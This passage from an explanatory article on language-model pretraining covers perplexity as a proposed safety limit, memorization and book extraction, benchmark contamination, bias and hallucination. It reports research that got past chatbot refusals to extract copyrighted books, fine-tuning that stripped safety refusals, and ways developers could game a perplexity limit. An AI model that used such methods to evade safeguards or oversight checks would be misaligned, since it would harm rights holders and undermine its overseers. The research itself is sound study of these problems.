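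They tested two predictions. In the first test, they saved copies of a model at several points during fine-tuning and found that it was consistently easier to train a later copy to answer like an earlier one than the reverse. In the second, they fine-tuned models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. The reviews from models that had seen more positive examples became less positive faster at first, then levelled off. This effect was stronger in bigger models and in models with more pretraining.

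"Drift" is a slightly misleading word, because a model's parameters don't change unless somebody trains it. The practical worry is about people who fine-tune a finished model, on purpose or carelessly. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with 10 harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. That fits elasticity, but it also fits a simpler explanation that several of the same researchers proposed the next year, which is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so there isn't much to undo. Neither result shows that reinforcement learning on the scale of 2026 is as easy to reverse. Whether attitudes that a model picks up from writing about AI outlast post-training is a separate question.

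### OpenAI's perplexity series

Almost all of this evidence comes from small or open models. In November 2026, however, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, which gives the log-perplexity (the average loss) of its base models since GPT-3.5 on text kept out of training. That text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's internal codebase, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

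Microsoft soon added a figure for its MAI-2 Base, measured on the same code with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said it was in the same range as the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
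| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | (Microsoft's model) |
| The model that began to solve open maths problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | "Groundbreaking" results in mathematics |
| None described yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities, as yet unknown |

The values are much lower than Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 because code is more repetitive than prose. Pachocki expects the next important range to be where the model's uncertainty about each token falls to one bit, the same as for a coin toss.

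He thinks pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, and later methods such as reinforcement learning bring them out. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, takes a similar view. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it. He reads OpenAI's graph as confirmation that pretraining kept improving while reinforcement learning got the attention.

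The graph supports that view less in the middle of the period. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI on his blog, thezvi, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the much larger GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5. The big improvements start with GPT-5.3 and continue through GPT-6.2 to an unnamed internal model. Sutskever's forecast looks right for about a year after he made it, at least at OpenAI, and wrong after that. OpenAI attributes the steep drop in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems automating the work.

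### Reasons for doubt

OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96 even if its total loss stayed the same. The flat stretch could therefore hide some real progress. A tokenizer change can't explain the drop since GPT-5.3 unless OpenAI switched again.

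Mowshowitz also says that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. He reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

The choice of text seems a bigger problem. If a company puts more code into its training mix, its models will predict code better, whether or not they improve at anything else, and developers had strong commercial reasons to do that in 2026. Kim and colleagues' experiments with word frequencies showed how much a match between corpus and test can change a score. OpenAI calls code a poor proxy for the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on, and says it reported this dataset because it is the one the company relies on most. A second series of losses, measured on ordinary prose, would help a great deal.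 Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the drop came from bigger runs.

The series also doesn't show that lower loss caused the breakthroughs in mathematics. As Mowshowitz notes, everything about these models improves over time, so any two measures will move together. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which values, and that written-out reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without changing its perplexity.

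He also points out that the scale is hard to interpret, because the loss on this code can't reach zero and nobody knows its lowest possible value. If that value is 0.2, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes an eighth of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.5, the same step removes more than a quarter.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross these limits until they could monitor and understand their models well enough to meet some concrete milestone. He expects AI systems to start finding better pretraining methods themselves, possibly in 2027, and doubts that safety research will keep up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

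A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over the more familiar cap on compute, which is that it accounts for better algorithms that let a developer train a stronger model with the same compute. Comparing perplexity between companies is harder. Microsoft could do it because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's code. For everyone else, Suleyman suggests bits per byte and new shared test sets.

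In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version of a perplexity limit, in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, and they think the limit would help, but less than other proposals for doing so.

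Because the limit sets a minimum perplexity, a developer could cheat by making its model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity on any test text containing a Z. A subtler change would also work. If a model with a loss of 0.70 learned to give a probability of one in a billion to tokens that make up 1% of the test, each of those tokens would have a loss of 20.7 nats, and the average would rise to about 0.90, close to GPT-4's. To detect cheating, auditors could read the training code and data, or train the model briefly to see whether its predictions recover. But some cases would be hard to judge, such as when a developer switches to predicting several tokens at once for ordinary technical reasons.

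A second problem is that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit is in place, without using them. These methods could leak, or allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities once the limit was lifted or broken. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. They note that nearly every way of slowing AI down creates one, and that a delay is still worthwhile unless the later acceleration outweighs the time gained.

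They most doubt the premise that pretraining is the part to control. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still more capable systems without breaking the perplexity limit. They think this would make the limit incomplete, but harmful only if it replaced better measures. They would support the limit even as it stands, with a reasonable third party judging compliance, and much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

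## What do models remember word for word?

Pretraining lowers a model's loss on most text, but on some passages in the corpus the loss falls almost to zero, and the model can then reproduce them word for word. A model has memorized a training passage if training caused it to assign that exact passage an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorized passage. Researchers have been unable to extract some memorized passages with any prompt they have tried, so a failed extraction doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized the passage.

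### Measuring extraction

In the usual test, researchers prompt a model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Early studies mostly tried each passage once, picking the most probable token at every step. That doesn't show how often the passage would come out in ordinary use, where a program draws tokens at random. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates p, the probability that the model produces exactly those 50 tokens, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each one. This takes one pass over the passage instead of thousands of generated answers.

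In n independent attempts, the passage comes out at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is the pass@k formula again. If p is 1%, 100 attempts succeed with a probability of 63%, and 300 attempts with 95%.

A p of 1% is very high for a 50-token passage, since a model that gave every token a probability of 90% would have a p of only 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They checked this threshold on a novel published in 2025, after the training cutoff of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage in the novel had a p below 10⁻¹⁵.

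Shorter passages are much weaker evidence of memorization, because a good model can often predict them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on only 10 tokens from each Wikipedia passage. The model got them exactly right for 7.5% of passages from its training text, but also for about 1.8% of similar passages it had never seen. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore ordinary prediction.

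Another method searches for a short prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence. It worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model, Llama 2 13B, was trained.

The 2026 paper addresses this by comparing each passage with matched text that the model can't have seen. Suppose a researcher collects 999 unseen passages from the same kind of source, calculates p for each and takes the tenth highest value as the threshold. Another unseen passage then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it. This guarantee depends on the comparison passages being similar and unseen, which is hard to ensure for web text.

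For long passages, this test can lower the threshold a great deal. On books, the thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A passage just above such a threshold has left a trace in the model, but nobody could extract it by sampling. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve "extractable" for passages that pass the test and would almost certainly appear in the output within a realistic number of attempts.

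### What makes memorization more likely

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues made many of the early measurements of memorization. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts that they first extracted hundreds of exact training sequences, then showed that memorization consistently increases with the size of the model and the number of times a text occurs in the corpus. They also found that longer prompts elicit more memorized text.

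Repetition matters because later training on other text can partly undo the effect of a single gradient step, but a passage that appears thousands of times is reinforced each time. For example, most of the models in the 2025 book study could reproduce little of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*, but the seven largest, from four companies, had all memorized the same two passages, both of which contain lines widely quoted online.

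Longer prompts also extracted more of *Beloved*. About 12.5% of the novel was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were not extracted at any prompt length tested.

A model's size predicts its average memorization across books more reliably than its memorization of any one book. Newer Llama models also tend to memorize more than older ones of about the same size, even though all were trained on the same collection of books. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to choices made in training but can't tell which ones.

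### How much of a book?

That collection, Books3, holds nearly 200,000 pirated books. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 of them on 14 models. They chose half at random and half by hand, and the hand-picked half included popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. They moved through each book 10 characters at a time, testing a new 100-token window at every step, and measured how much of the book lay inside at least one passage that the model could continue with a given probability.

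| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
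| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96% of the Harry Potter book and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta, is closer to typical. Both large Llama models had memorized less than 2% of the text in most of the 200 books.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. This average is a reasonable estimate of how much of its training text the model retains, but an author can learn almost nothing from it about how much of their own book the model memorized.

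Extracting many short passages requires already having the book, because its text supplies the prompts. So the researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the Harry Potter book and let it continue from its own output, always following the most probable text. They added only chapter headings, where the model tried to stop. The result matched the 304-page book with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, and many of the differences were in formatting or spelling. The model would reproduce few other books this closely.

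### Commercial systems

Anyone can download a Llama model and run it without restrictions. Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text and may also filter its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

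| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request, but the researchers had to get past refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1. The researchers recovered more than 94% of four books from Claude. Two of these, the Harry Potter book and *1984*, are under copyright in the United States.

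The table can't be used to rank the systems, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and mostly report the single run that recovered the most text. The books aren't typical either, since the researchers mainly picked titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized. Even so, most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The figures are also only a lower bound on what the models have memorized. For example, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but further experiments recovered more text from it. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, and none of the systems could continue its opening.

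GPT-4.1 also wrote pages that followed the plot and characters of *A Game of Thrones*, but no passage matched the book closely enough to count as extraction. Copyright can cover that kind of imitation too, so an extraction score doesn't measure everything that might matter to a court.

### Does the model contain a copy?

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, think models store some passages of their training text, though most of it leaves only general patterns. If a model writes out a long passage that wasn't in the prompt, the information must be in its parameters, even though nobody can point to where. Lemley and Cooper refine the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a "blurry JPEG" of the web by adding that some parts of the picture are perfectly sharp. They find it too simple to call models copying machines, as authors who sue AI companies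 tend to do, or to say that models contain only statistical correlations, as the companies reply.

Adi Haviv and colleagues reject the conclusion, arguing that extraction depends too heavily on the prompt and on what the experimenter already knows. They compare it to reconstructing an image from a brain scan, where a recognizable picture appears only after a separate step. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction has no separate step, because the model under study produces the text itself. The prompt only affects whether the model outputs a passage that training had already stored in it.

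Arithmetic coding can quantify this dispute. If a model assigns a passage probability p, someone who has the model needs about −log₂ p further bits to recover the passage exactly. A 50-token passage takes up about 1,600 bits as plain text, but someone with the model needs only about 10 bits if p is 0.1%, and about 90 if p is 10⁻²⁷. However, with a model that had Chinchilla's predicted loss, even an ordinary 50-token passage that it had never seen would take only about 140 bits. Whether a model contains a text is therefore a matter of degree. The objection about prompts has some force for a passage that needs 90 further bits, but very little for a whole novel that the model can reproduce from its first few words.

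Courts in Munich and London have reached opposite conclusions about whether a model is itself a copy, though the cases involved different models and kinds of work. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases.) By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*.

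### Personal data

Models can memorize a private person's details even if few copies appear in the training data, though repetition makes memorization more likely. Carlini and colleagues' first extractions, from GPT-2 in 2021, included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some of the extracted text occurred in only one training document. Later researchers also extracted training text from commercial systems, despite their safeguards, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*.

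A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, but reproducing one can still be good evidence of memorization because it is hard to guess. Even if the area code is obvious, seven random digits have a 1 in 10 million chance of being right. A common ten-word phrase might be far more probable, which would make it weaker evidence.

People who write in a small language may also be more exposed, because within groups of similar languages, models tend to memorize more from the languages with less training text. A developer can't show that a model is free of someone's data by trying a few prompts, because a failed extraction proves little. These studies don't establish how often current assistants reveal personal details in ordinary use.

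### What reduces memorization?

Deduplication has the clearest measured effect on memorization. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized passages about a tenth as often. But common deduplication methods compare whole documents, so a sentence quoted on a thousand otherwise different pages stays in the corpus a thousand times. Developers who are short of text also have a reason to train on it for several epochs, which brings back some of the repetition that deduplication removed.

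Leaving a work out of the corpus also reduces how much of it a model memorizes, though not always to zero. Microsoft's Phi 4 didn't train on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, they could extract only four small parts of the book. These seem to be famous quotations also found on many web pages, including one from the King James Bible and another from a speech by Barack Obama. The evidence compares different models rather than the same model trained with and without the book, but the pattern is hard to explain in any other way.

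Refusals and output filters leave the memorized text in the parameters. They can make extraction slower and more expensive, as with GPT-4.1, but they can't protect a model that people download and run themselves.

### Test questions in the training text

Memorization also undermines the tests that developers use to compare models. If a benchmark's questions and answers are in the corpus, which researchers call contamination, a high score may partly reflect recall. GPT-3's developers had this problem in 2020, and the Qwen model that could complete MATH-500 questions is a later example.

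SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of programming ability after OpenAI introduced it in 2024. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug in one of 12 public Python projects. The model has to fix the code, and hidden tests check the fix. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

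Part of the trouble came from flawed tasks rather than memorization. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Some tests rejected correct repairs because of details such as the name of a function, and others checked for features missing from the task description. A model that solved every task in the benchmark except the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

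Flawed tasks also helped expose contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had probably appeared in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem. In one published example, GPT-5.2 received a hint that the program shouldn't query its database when the username is missing, and a competent programmer could guess much of the repair from that. In another, Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and produced the repair with the right line numbers, which is much harder to explain without memorization. OpenAI doesn't give the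 share of contaminated tasks or estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI initially recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete repair. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The company also advises test makers to password-protect published datasets and to include marker strings that let developers filter them out of training text. Private tests avoid most contamination, but outsiders must trust whoever keeps the questions.

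## Whose language, views and errors do models take in?

A model can reproduce only a small part of its corpus word for word, but the rest influences it too. Training raises the probability of whatever occurs often, whether a spelling, an opinion, a false claim or an insult. Such a pattern in a finished assistant didn't necessarily come from the corpus, because post-training may have added or strengthened it.

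### English, mostly American

English accounts for 50% to 60% of web content, according to figures cited by Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* Its share of training text has often been higher, at about 93% for GPT-3 and 90% for Meta's Llama 2. Speakers of other languages are at a disadvantage even before training starts, because tokenizers split text in rarer languages into more pieces. The same message costs more to process and takes up more of the text a model can handle at once.

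English text has a similar imbalance. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted them in six pretraining corpora. Where the two varieties spell a word differently, the American spelling made up between 73% (Wikipedia) and 87% (a collection of books) of occurrences. Where they use different words, the American share was 61% to 75%. Nayeem and Rafiei call this overrepresentation relative to an even split, which is a debatable baseline. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, but schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia also follow British conventions.

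If a model learned only these frequencies and a word's American spelling appeared 75% of the time, that spelling would have a loss of −ln 0.75, or 0.29 nats, and the British spelling a loss of −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats. Real models also use context, such as a British spelling earlier in the document. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore tested pairs of sentences that differed in a single form and had the same number of tokens. All five base models and their five post-trained versions had a higher average loss on the British sentences.

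Requiring equal numbers of tokens matters because tokenizers also favour American forms. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the British words in the vocabulary pairs into 2.57 tokens on average, and the American ones into 2.21. Developers can inherit this bias from one another. StableLM-2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer splits every word in the test exactly where GPT-4's does.

The researchers then had ten models answer questions in about 50 words and classified the answers by comparing their phrases with those in American and British books. Between 66% and 79% of the answers were classified as American. The same classifier gave 72% to 80% for the six corpora, so the models seem to reproduce the mixture they learned from rather than exaggerate it.

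Asking for British English reduced the models' use of American English, but much of it often remained. On encyclopedic questions, GPT-4o's share of American English fell from 79% to 45%, while StableLM-2's fell only from 74% to 70%. The classifier mistakes about 10% of British news passages for American ones. That error rate is too low to explain these results unless the classifier does much worse on short answers.

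Post-training probably strengthens the default to American English. All 21 public post-training datasets in the study favoured American forms, and the loss gap was wider after post-training in all five models. To establish the cause, someone would have to post-train the same base model on datasets that differ only in their variety of English.

### Political views

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the corpora of three model families and used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral.

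| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example conversations | Fine-tuning Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Pairs of answers | Preference training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

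The classifier missed left-leaning news articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets showed an imbalance in the same direction.

To connect the text with the models, Ceron and colleagues scored each corpus on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

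With 300 documents in favour of a policy and 100 against, the score is 0.5. They then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European websites that help people decide how to vote. They worded each statement in 72 ways, since models often change their answer when the wording changes, and sampled 30 answers to each version.

Across the eight issues, the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data. But the four pretraining corpora also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's views would match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Each correlation also rests on only eight points, and the one for Pythia wasn't statistically significant because the model gave so many unusable answers. The study shows that models' views resemble those in web text generally. To show that a particular mix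 of documents produces particular views, researchers would need to vary the political text and hold everything else fixed, as Kim and colleagues did with word frequencies.

The comparison between training stages is more useful because it shows that post-training didn't create the leaning. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant. But the post-training data contained a more lopsided selection of political documents, and the finished model's stances were stronger on most issues, though base models also answer less consistently, which pulls their scores towards zero. Only Olmo 3 had public data for every stage, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

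Ceron and colleagues argue that developers should document what their training text contains so that others can trace where a model's views come from. They doubt that political neutrality is possible, and they don't recommend balancing the corpus.

### Prejudice about dialect

Asking a model for its opinion of a group may not reveal much about how it treats members of that group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this without mentioning race. They gave models tweets in African American English, such as one about bad dreams that "be feelin too real", and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the writer.

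GPT-4's strongest associations with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, its strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Psychologists have surveyed Americans' racial stereotypes since 1933, and the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than the stereotypes recorded in any of those surveys. Appalachian English and text with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard writing can't explain it.

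The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in hypothetical murder trials. These weren't real decisions, but employers already use AI systems to screen applicants.

GPT-2, which had no post-training, associated African American English with "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". Its explicit descriptions of African Americans were also fairly negative, whereas those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were entirely positive. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback hides the prejudice without removing it. This is plausible, but they compared different models rather than the same model before and after post-training. They also inferred that the prejudice came from the corpus because many people hold it, and did not trace it to particular documents.

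The corpora contain very little of the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Filters such as C4's list of banned words are partly responsible. A model may therefore learn about the dialect largely from people who don't speak it.

Post-training can also add bias. The same paper reports that reward models, which score answers during preference training, often give lower scores to text in African American English and are about 4% less accurate on it. An assistant trained with these scores would learn to avoid the dialect.

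More recent tests collect models' judgements differently. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets on a scale, either separately or next to a version in the other dialect, and found more bias in direct comparisons, which matters for anyone who uses a model to rank job applicants. Good test material is harder to find for other dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), which covers housing decisions, used a model to write its Nigerian English sentences. Two native speakers checked the sentences, but they still partly reflect a model's version of Nigerian English.

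### Rare facts

If many pages repeat a false claim, a model may assign it a higher probability than the truth. Post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Models also get facts wrong when hardly any page mentions them, even if no page contains the mistake. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer a question more accurately when more of their pretraining documents mention both its subject and its answer.

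Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a base model would make such errors even if everything in its corpus were true. They use birthdays as an example. Suppose a corpus states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are about someone whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, another birthday statement from the same source would have about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. The model can't work out that person's birthday from other people's, so if it names a date, it will be right about once in 365 tries. If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them, the model will get about 20% of them wrong.

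In this argument, the people mentioned once matter only for estimating how many people the corpus leaves out. The errors concern the people left out, and the model may have perfectly memorized the birthdays of those mentioned once.

In their proof, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is true, when half the statements are true and half are random errors. A language model can judge statements by accepting those to which it assigns more than a certain probability. The proof shows that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging. A model can judge birthdays it has never seen no better than chance, so when it writes one, it will almost always be wrong.

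The exact result for facts without a pattern is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. Here s is the number of facts stated exactly once divided by N, the total number of statements, and m is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, or 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. To calculate it, take all the answers that the model gives a probability above 1/m, and compare their total probability under the model with how often they really occur. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the formula gives:

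| Birthday statements, N | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | none |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The 20% figure is therefore a good approximation only for a very large set of facts.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave those answers too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would lower the loss, and training would normally have made that change. OpenAI's own measurements support this for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

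The argument's assumptions limit how well it applies to real models. It assumes that each fact is random and independent of the others, but many real facts follow patterns. For example, a person's name gives some information about their nationality. It also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the corpus. Users will get fewer errors if they ask only about famous scientists and more if they ask about their neighbours.

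The argument doesn't explain every kind of invented fact, either. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper with a simpler version of the bound, points out that few article titles are likely to appear only once on the web. So the argument gives no statistical reason why models had to make up references, though they often did.

The bound also doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished assistant. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, although it would be terrible at predicting text. Post-training could teach a model to give that answer only when it is unsure, though this would make it somewhat less calibrated in the sense of δ. Kalai and colleagues think this hasn't happened enough because developers optimize for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On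 such a test, a model that is 20% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3 (the paper mistakenly says 2). Guessing at 20% confidence would lose 2.2 points on average, while guessing at exactly 75% would average zero. This would remove the incentive to guess when confidence is low, but the model would still need to estimate its confidence accurately.

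### Removing, labelling or keeping toxic text

Web corpora also contain insults, threats and slurs. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) found that language models sometimes produced toxic text even without a prompt. Further training on more carefully chosen text made toxic output rarer, but prompts could still trigger it. This suggests that removing toxic text before pretraining might work better than correcting the model afterwards.

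In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), models trained on versions of C4 and the Pile that had been filtered to remove toxic text wrote less of it, but they were worse at recognizing it and scored lower in most areas of question answering. Filtering for quality instead made models more likely to write toxic text, so developers can't assume that well-written pages are polite.

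A second option is to leave the text in and label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues scored each piece of training text automatically and put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. The model learned to predict both kinds, and the researchers then prompted it with the "good" marker. This balanced avoiding bad text and keeping general abilities better than the other methods they compared, including filtering. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, combined labels with filtering, rewritten versions of harmful pages and examples of refusals. The resulting models complied with fewer harmful requests.

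Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested keeping toxic text without labels and adding more of it. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the training data. They expected that a model with more examples of toxicity would represent it more distinctly. A network has to represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, so some features overlap. In a small artificial experiment, the features that were rare in training overlapped most. Suppressing a feature that overlaps with unrelated ones would disturb those too.

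Small classifiers did detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal vectors of the model trained with 25% 4chan. The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads away from the toxic direction as the model writes. The table shows the loss on ordinary web text and automatic toxicity scores, where 100 is the most toxic, for continuations of prompts about minority groups.

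| Method | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

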